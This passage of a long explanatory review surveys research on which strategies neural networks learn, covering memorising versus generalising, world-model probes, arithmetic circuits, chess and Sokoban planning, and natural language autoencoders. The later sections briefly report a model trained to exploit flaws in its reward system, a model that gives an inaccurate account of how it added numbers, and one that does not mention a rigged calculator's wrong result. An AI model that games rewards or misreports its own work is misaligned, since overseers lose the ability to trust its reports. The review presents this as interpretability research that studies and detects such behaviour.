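| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

The switch comes at 40,000 steps, when the two terms are equal. If more training tasks doubled the complexity term to 8 and changed nothing else, the switch would come at 160,000 steps. The time to the switch can therefore grow faster than the complexity gap, and if Δ*L* became very small, a model might never switch in practice.

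To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues trained models with 72 combinations of settings, such as network width and sequence length. For each combination, they compared 11 levels of diversity at many points in training. They fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* to 80% of these cases and held back the rest. The formula's predictions closely matched the models' outputs, with an average *R*² of 0.97 for linear rules (1 would be a perfect fit), rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and agreement of 0.92 for classification.

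The predicted weights also correlated with the relative distances at 0.98 to 0.99. This evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same kind of outputs they used to compute the distances. More impressively, the formula describes a whole grid of training times and levels of diversity with only three fitted numbers. An earlier method, which fitted the weights separately for every case, would have needed over 900 for many of these grids.

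The formula also predicted that the switch to memorising would come disproportionately later as diversity increased. This happened in the urn task, but the last two switches deviated from the predicted times as the move towards memorising slowed. These runs took up to ten million steps.

Wider networks memorised more. The formula doesn't include the network's width, so the researchers fitted it separately for each width. The fitted value of *β*, which controls the penalty for complexity, fell as width increased. This describes the effect of width well, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than a correct prediction for an untested width would be.

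The theory also needed some adjustments. The researchers left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor matches the models well. In three combinations, the compression estimate failed to capture how easily the transformers memorised a few items, so they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, a fix they call heuristic. The length of a Python program need not reflect how hard the same strategy is for a transformer to learn.

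### Four predictors instead of two

A model may have choices other than memorising and generalising. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols from *Markov chains*, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. To predict the next symbol, a model can count how often each symbol occurs, or how often each symbol follows another. After the sequence ABABABABA, counting single symbols makes A slightly more likely than B, while counting which symbol follows which makes B much more likely, because B has followed every earlier A.

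A model can use either kind of count to predict directly or to identify which training chain produced the sequence, which gives four predictors:

| | Counts of single symbols | Counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from the counts | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Identify a training chain | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

The researchers compared the transformers' outputs with those of all four strategies throughout training, on sequences from both training chains and new chains. Nearly all the transformers began close to 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more, they jumped to 2-Gen, and many of them later drifted to 2-Mem. The researchers estimate that above about 7,000 chains this drift would never happen, because the network can't store so many chains. They got this figure by extrapolating from how long the drift took with fewer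 chains.

The first threshold seems to depend on which strategy develops faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed down the part of the network that learns 2-Gen, and rose about tenfold when they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain.

They also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Some networks soon switched to 2-Gen, while others had still not done so when training ended. A network's design and training data were therefore not enough to predict which strategy it would learn.

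The comparison was also harder with four predictors. When there were many chains, 1-Gen and 1-Mem both gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten symbols, so a model's predictions could be close to both. The researchers therefore also measured which earlier symbols the model used.

### How a model extrapolates

For more complicated tasks, researchers may know what information a good strategy should use but be unable to specify its exact output for every input. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a trained model uses such information by giving it new tasks with only a few examples. Many rules fit a few examples, so the model's answers to other inputs depend on its *inductive bias*, the way it tends to extrapolate.

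Vafa and colleagues' *inductive bias probe* starts from a candidate *world model*, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting position on the board. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the AI model further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples and compared the copies' answers on other inputs.

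If a model extrapolates from the position, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer. Lists that lead to different positions should often get different answers. The probe has a score for each requirement:

- *R-IB* = P(same answer | same state)
- *D-IB* = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that always answers 1 meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second, so both scores are needed. The researchers rescaled them so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

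The table shows results for Othello and for a simpler task, in which a point moves left or right among five positions on a line. "Pretrained" models had first learned to predict the next move. The untrained transformer received only the small sets of labelled examples. LSTM and Mamba-2 are network designs that process a sequence step by step.

| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
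|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

After pretraining, every model's top move was legal at least about 90% of the time in Othello and always legal on the line. But pretraining on Othello barely changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB. Learning to choose legal moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board position in new tasks.

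Vafa and colleagues then tested another candidate strategy, grouping Othello positions by their legal moves. Two different positions can allow exactly the same moves, and a model can predict legal moves without distinguishing them. The researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. All the models were more likely to give the same answer for both positions when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers trained a model to reproduce the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

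### A model of orbits without Newton's law

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers used these quantities as the state and applied a version of the probe for continuous values. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

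They also trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One of them made the force proportional to

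cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)).

A comparison model that received the true state led to Newton's formula every time.

Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law. These results are therefore good evidence that the model didn't apply Newton's law, but they don't show that it had five laws of its own. The force test is also difficult because a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both does contain this information. Symbolic regression then returned a force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which is also wrong.

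### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its symbol had an *R*² of about 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances well.

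They trained new transformers directly on the numerical coordinates. At first, small prediction errors built up until a planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the training inputs largely prevented this. They then varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network could use for each prediction.

Newton's laws need only two. If a planet was at *x*<sub>i−1</sub> and is now at *x*<sub>i</sub>, its next position is approximately

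*x*<sub>i+1</sub> ≈ 2*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i−1</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the researchers' units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1. With their time step of 0.2, gravity moves its next position by about 0.04.

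A network that receives many of a planet's past positions could also fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, without calculating a force. This would work because planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler found.

To distinguish between these strategies, Liu and colleagues checked how accurately a linear formula could recover two sets of quantities from the network's internal activity:

| Context length | Force (Newton), *R*² | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler), *R*² |
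|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Context length, a setting unrelated to gravity, therefore determined which set of quantities the network represented more precisely. Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the model with the smallest error would have favoured Kepler's strategy. Whether this strategy counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Continuing an ellipse is a sound way to predict these orbits, but it gives no force law that would also apply where the paths are not ellipses. The researchers speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

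The evidence for the two strategies is less direct than the labels "Newton" and "Kepler" suggest. An *R*² of 0.9 means each network also contained much of the information the other strategy needs. In these simulations the sun had a fixed position and strength, so the force depended only on where the planet was. Recovering a quantity from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it to make predictions.

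Liu and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Vafa and colleagues, who tested how a model adapts to new tasks. Liu and colleagues looked for particular quantities inside networks trained on simpler data. A network could represent the force precisely and still use it poorly after further training on a few examples.

### Strategies nobody wrote down

All these methods compare a model only with the candidates researchers have thought of. Suppose the model that gave 0.62 in the coin example uses a third rule, which counts tosses like the generalising predictor but slightly favours heads by adding 1.44 imaginary heads and 0.56 imaginary tails. After six heads in ten tosses, this rule gives 7.44/12, or 0.62. The model's relative distance is 0.20, although it doesn't memorise the coins at all.

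Testing more inputs can reveal the mistake. After four heads in ten tosses, a model that mixes the two original predictors, with a fifth of the weight on memorising, would give 0.38. The rule that favours heads gives 0.45, which no mixture can produce because it is higher than the output of either predictor. But the relative distance here would be 0, and averaging it with the earlier 0.20 would hide the problem again. Researchers need to check how well the best mixture fits on many different inputs before they interpret a model's place between two strategies.

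Wurgaft and colleagues found that mixtures of their two predictors closely matched the transformers' outputs after the earliest part of training. This is good evidence against a third strategy that behaves differently on the inputs they tested. But they fitted and tested their formula only on sequences from the training tasks, so the transformers could still be using a strategy that behaves differently on other inputs.

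A poor fit is harder to interpret. The orbit model's failure to match Newton's law doesn't show what it did instead. Someone had to think of Kepler's ellipses before Liu and colleagues could look for them in their own networks. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify a world model before using their probe. For Othello, they found a better candidate by asking what the training task required. This approach is sensible but much harder to apply to a large language model, whose training text covers a vast range of tasks that nobody can describe with a few formulas.

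Even when a network's outputs match a formula's perfectly, the match doesn't show how the network computes them. Gibson and colleagues found that their transformers carried out 2-Gen by looking for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what came next. They then built a simpler network that couldn't search this way. When trained on enough chains, it made nearly the same predictions by averaging information about all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence.

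## Tracing the computation inside the network

Gibson and colleagues' two networks made nearly the same predictions in different ways, so telling them apart required examining their internal workings. Researchers who study these workings look for a *circuit*, a small set of a network's parts that performs most of the computation for a task. They usually find it by *activation patching*, which means changing the network's internal values.

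Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this technique to study how language models do sums. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and ran it again with the output of one part replaced by that part's output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part matters, the right answer to the first problem (158) should become less probable, or the answer to the second (38) more probable. They measured the effect as

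*E* = ½ [(P\*(*r*′) − P(*r*′)) / P(*r*′) + (P(*r*) − P\*(*r*)) / P\*(*r*)],

where *r* is the first answer, *r*′ is the second, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.02, *E* is ½ (1 + 1) = 1.

### A bag of heuristics

The study covered four language models, none of which had received extra training in arithmetic. Its main results are for Llama-3-8B. Every number was small enough for the model to read or write as a single unit of text, so the model had to produce the answer in one step, with no written working.

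A transformer alternates between attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process each position separately. Patching showed that a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

To check this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the right answer's score survived. Let *NL* be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

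*F* = (*NL*<sub>circuit</sub> − *NL*<sub>nothing</sub>) / (*NL*<sub>whole model</sub> − *NL*<sub>nothing</sub>),

where "nothing" means that every part has its average value. If *NL* is 1 for the whole model, 0.5 for nothing and 0.98 for the circuit, *F* is 0.96, which was the actual average over the four operations. This is a narrower use of the word than usual, since a circuit can preserve the score without anyone knowing what it computes. The figure also isn't a percentage of sums answered correctly.

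Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. When they plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, many plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular digits or remainders after division. The researchers call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

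Such rules can together produce an exact answer. In an invented example, one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer ending in 8, and a third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points, so the network can pick it as the answer to a subtraction problem without any neuron doing the subtraction.

To classify the neurons, the researchers listed the problems that activated each one most strongly and compared them with the problems that fit a given rule. If the overlap was above 0.6, they assigned the neuron to that rule. They classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation this way. This figure depends on a list of rules that people wrote after looking at the plots, and a neuron could match several of them.

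Switching neurons off is a stronger test. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%. For most rules, it fell less on problems that didn't fit. The account predicts a partial drop, because other rules still support the right answer. In a second test, the researchers identified the rules that should apply to a given problem and disabled the best-matching neurons for all of them. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the best-matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

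The account explains errors less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules does not seem to be the cause. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong, which suggests that some rules fire unreliably or have too weak an effect. This does little to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

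Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. They found that the earliest version that was good at arithmetic already used the heuristics, and they saw no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced. But the saved versions were 10,000 training steps apart, and the first came after 23,000 steps.

The neurons in a bag of heuristics respond to the numbers and the operator, which are the information the task is about, so this strategy is a different kind of shortcut from relying on the copyright tag on the horse pictures. It is valid but limited in range, because its rules are tied to particular intervals and digits, while the method taught in schools works for numbers of any size. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school method needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

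Language models seem to use a shortcut when they add. Someone who writes a sum from left to right has to know whether the columns further right will produce a carry. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models check only the next column. In 147 + 255, the middle column adds up to 9, so whether the first digit is 3 or 4 depends on the last column, which the models don't check at that point. Such cases are harder when there are more than two numbers to add, and all the models in the study had trouble with those sums.

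### The same sums in words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only bare arithmetic expressions. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons also work on word problems and Python code. Llama-3-8B got 75% of 2,520 multiplications right as bare expressions, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each form and kept those near the top of all three lists. In the *keep-only* test, they replaced all other neurons in the later layers with average values. With 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, the model retained nearly all of its score for addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division needed more neurons. In the *knockout* test, they replaced only the shared neurons, and the score dropped quickly. Random groups of the same size had little effect in either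 test. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only in combination with the components that prepare their input.

In a third experiment, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the model used the same circuit when it failed, but with different activity.

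That conclusion goes a little too far. The copied activity came from a run in which the model had already worked out the right answer to the same problem, so the copying may simply have transferred that answer. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons can write the answer whatever the form of the question. It doesn't identify what went wrong in the failed run. The error could have occurred at an earlier step, such as picking out the numbers from a story.

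The neurons also had less consistent roles than the word "invariant" suggests. Only 30.6% of them matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). But for any two forms, about three quarters of the rule types assigned to a neuron in either form were assigned to it in both.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a different method to study addition. Because a single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a *replacement model* that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku but has *features*, units that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given question and drew the result as an *attribution graph*.

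The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a feature for Texas between the question and the answer, which suggested that the model first worked out the state. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the Texas feature and putting in one for California, after which the original model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph split into two paths. One combined the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum of around 92. The other used only the last digits. It included a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

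When asked how it got the answer, the model's output described the method taught in school: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and then added the tens. The graph showed no such steps. Presumably, the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, separately from learning to add. This explanation came after the answer, and models that write out their working before answering raise further questions.

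The last-digit feature was also active outside ordinary sums, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal issue from its volume number. So this part of the strategy is more general than a memorised list of sums, though it still recalls facts about pairs of digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts this mixture of lookup and estimation with small networks trained only on arithmetic, which can learn an orderly procedure for numbers with many digits.

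### Small networks that learn a whole algorithm

The clearest examples of complete algorithms come from networks trained on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock and worked out how it computed its answers.

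The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It can do this by multiplication because of identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The network places numbers on several circles, around which they advance at different speeds, and outputs the answer that best fits all the circles. Removing the components for these speeds ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm. This procedure treats every pair of numbers the same way, unlike the neurons for results between 150 and 180.

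Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found a second method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the method just described the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both give 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock, so both are on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza.

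A network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers on the circle if it uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock method. When the numbers are on nearly opposite sides, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, so the Pizza method gets a weak signal from that circle and has to rely on others. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, along with how the output responds to small changes in each number, to tell which method a network had learned.

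Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock method, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza method. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched rather abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks mixed methods or used neither. Networks using either the Clock or the Pizza could solve the task perfectly.

### Looking ahead in chess

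Chess requires thinking ahead, which arithmetic leaves little room for. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass. They asked whether it had learned to consider later moves without the search program's help.

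Leela's network keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They used puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, and took the replacement values from slightly altered positions. In many puzzles, patching the square where the player's second move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move would end. Blocking this connection hurt the network's choice more than blocking the head's other connections.

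Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Like the quantities recovered from the orbit models, this result would be weak evidence on its own, but together with the patching results it makes a good case that Leela's first move in these positions depends on a representation of a later one.

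This doesn't show that the network searches, meaning that it compares several continuations and chooses the best. It may have learned to recognise familiar patterns of attack and the squares that matter in them. The selected puzzles also required foresight, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025) followed up both points in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that the network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but the effects varied greatly between positions.

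### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network is recurrent, so it keeps internal values from one step to the next and can continue computing before it moves.

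The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They did the same for the player's route. The predictions formed whole paths from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra steps to compute before its first move.

To test whether the network follows these paths, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They then changed the network's internal values along the probes' directions to represent the longer route, and the network often took it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also used probes to control a similar network's moves. They noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a hard level, which gave it more time to compute.

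In Sokoban, the researchers changed a route represented in the network, and its later moves changed with it. This is stronger evidence of planning than the tunnel's relevance in Lapuschkin and colleagues' *Breakout* networks. But the researchers had to decide in advance which facts to look for and how to represent them on the grid, which is much easier in Sokoban than in a conversation.

### Descriptions written by a language model

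Reading a circuit takes a lot of work, and in most of the studies described so far, people had to guess what each part might represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the guessing in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method turns an *activation*, the list of internal values at one layer and one position in the text, into a few short paragraphs of English.

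A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to match the original activation more closely.

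The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model, some training runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. So they first trained both parts on Claude-written summaries of the input text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to contain much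 information hidden in their exact wording.

The method has uncovered at least one shortcut. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched to it, often before any obvious cue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The model had apparently learned to guess a writer's native language from slight hints.

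In another case, the model used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder helps automated investigators. They asked a language model to find out why another model behaved oddly. Researchers in an earlier study had deliberately trained that other model to exploit known flaws in its reward system. With the autoencoder, the investigator could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. The result depended on the layer, however, because output from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular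 flaws but not the general idea of exploiting them.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, promises an understanding of what Claude thinks but doesn't say. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training score can't support such a claim, because the reconstructor can succeed by identifying the activation without any information about what it does.

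They imagine a description with two parts: that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose lowers the score only if the new words move the reconstruction away from the target. The score depends on how close the reconstruction's numbers are to the target's, so a false statement can score as well as a true one if it leads to an equally close reconstruction.

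Several experiments support this argument about the score. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from a 2026 research training programme, took it to an extreme. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers asked Claude to write false summaries and used them to start the training of an autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They started another with ordinary summaries:

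| Starting summaries | FVE after training | Claims judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor may have relied mainly on this. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, reached 0.67. Training did remove some useless material. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, the verbaliser soon stopped producing it.

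Claims from the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were true much more often. They were right 64% of the time about the general theme of a text and 24% of the time about details. Yet the autoencoder's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder, so FVE is a poor guide to truth when comparing different models. It can also be a poor guide within one training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level as FVE rose, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the rate increased in three open models.

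The same paper identifies a kind of information that does not affect the score. Suppose an activation were a single number, and a description could say either "4 or 6" or "0 or 10". The best single guess is 5 in both cases, so reporting the correct pair does not improve the verbaliser's score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found false claims whose wording the reconstructor still needed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Slava Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

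Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to intervene on the model as well as scoring them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to related words. They then turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

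This is only moderate evidence of a plan, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention any number the model might give. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random change of the same kind. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't reappear when the researchers used the public version of the system.

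Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits changed the model's behaviour. They argue that the edited words picked out a different state, but that the experiment doesn't establish whether this state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They are right about this, and also that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. But a strategy can be described without knowing whether a state is a belief. If changing the represented reward changes the choice, the model is using information about the reward, and this use of information is half of a strategy.

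Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal the other half, the algorithm the model uses to turn this information into an answer. A description of an activation during 36 + 59 might mention a sum near 92 or a final 5, but it wouldn't show how the model combines them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the verbaliser writes up to 500 words or word pieces for each activation. It is therefore suited to finding hypotheses in selected passages, after which researchers can test each important one by intervention.

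### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even careful interventions may be consistent with more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every possible circuit and every interpretation of it. They found many circuits in the same network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and many interpretations that fitted a single circuit. They call these explanations *unidentifiable*, a term from statistics for a quantity that the data can't determine.

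One of the simplest logical functions is "exactly one of the two inputs is on". A network can compute it by checking whether at least one input is on and subtracting 1 if both are. It can also check for "only the first" and "only the second" and add the results:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Difference | Only first | Only second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
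| off, on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one network contains both methods and outputs the larger of their results. A keep-only test of either method succeeds on every input. Switching off either method alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tested only the first might conclude that it was unnecessary. The invented "horse or tag" rule poses the same difficulty, except that its two alternatives are in the picture rather than inside the network.

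Another weakness of attribution graphs is that they describe the replacement model rather than the original. Researchers accept a replacement if its outputs match the original's, but as Šekrst and Geld note, a different mechanism could produce the same outputs. Interventions such as the change from Texas to California reduce this risk because the original model produces the answer, but they don't remove it, since the features still come from the replacement.

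Arithmetic in language models may be a real example of one behaviour with several explanations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds around several circles at once. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in four models, including two of the same ones, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Both groups support their explanations with interventions.

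The bag-of-heuristics and Clock accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every result with a certain remainder follows a repeating pattern, and a position on a circle also represents a repeating pattern. Nikankin and colleagues took this view of an earlier study, which had found that language models use repeating patterns for addition. They argued that these patterns are only part of the mechanism, which also includes many other kinds of rule. To decide between them, researchers would need sums for which the accounts predict different errors after the same intervention. Naganna and colleagues' shared neurons passed both a keep-only and a knockout test. Passing both can rule out a complete spare circuit elsewhere in the same layers, but it can't show whether the neurons are better described as heuristics or as parts of a Clock.

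## Strategies as models describe them in words

Two groups that examined arithmetic in the same language models described the computation differently. Asking a model for its strategy takes much less work than examining its computation. A model can state the rule behind its answer, and many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, the text they produce while working towards an answer. Anyone can read this text without access to the network. But someone then has to decide which strategy it describes, and it may not match the process that produced the answer.

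### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models for both an answer and a rule. They borrow cognitive science's distinction between *performance*, the observed score, and *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

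The test was ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

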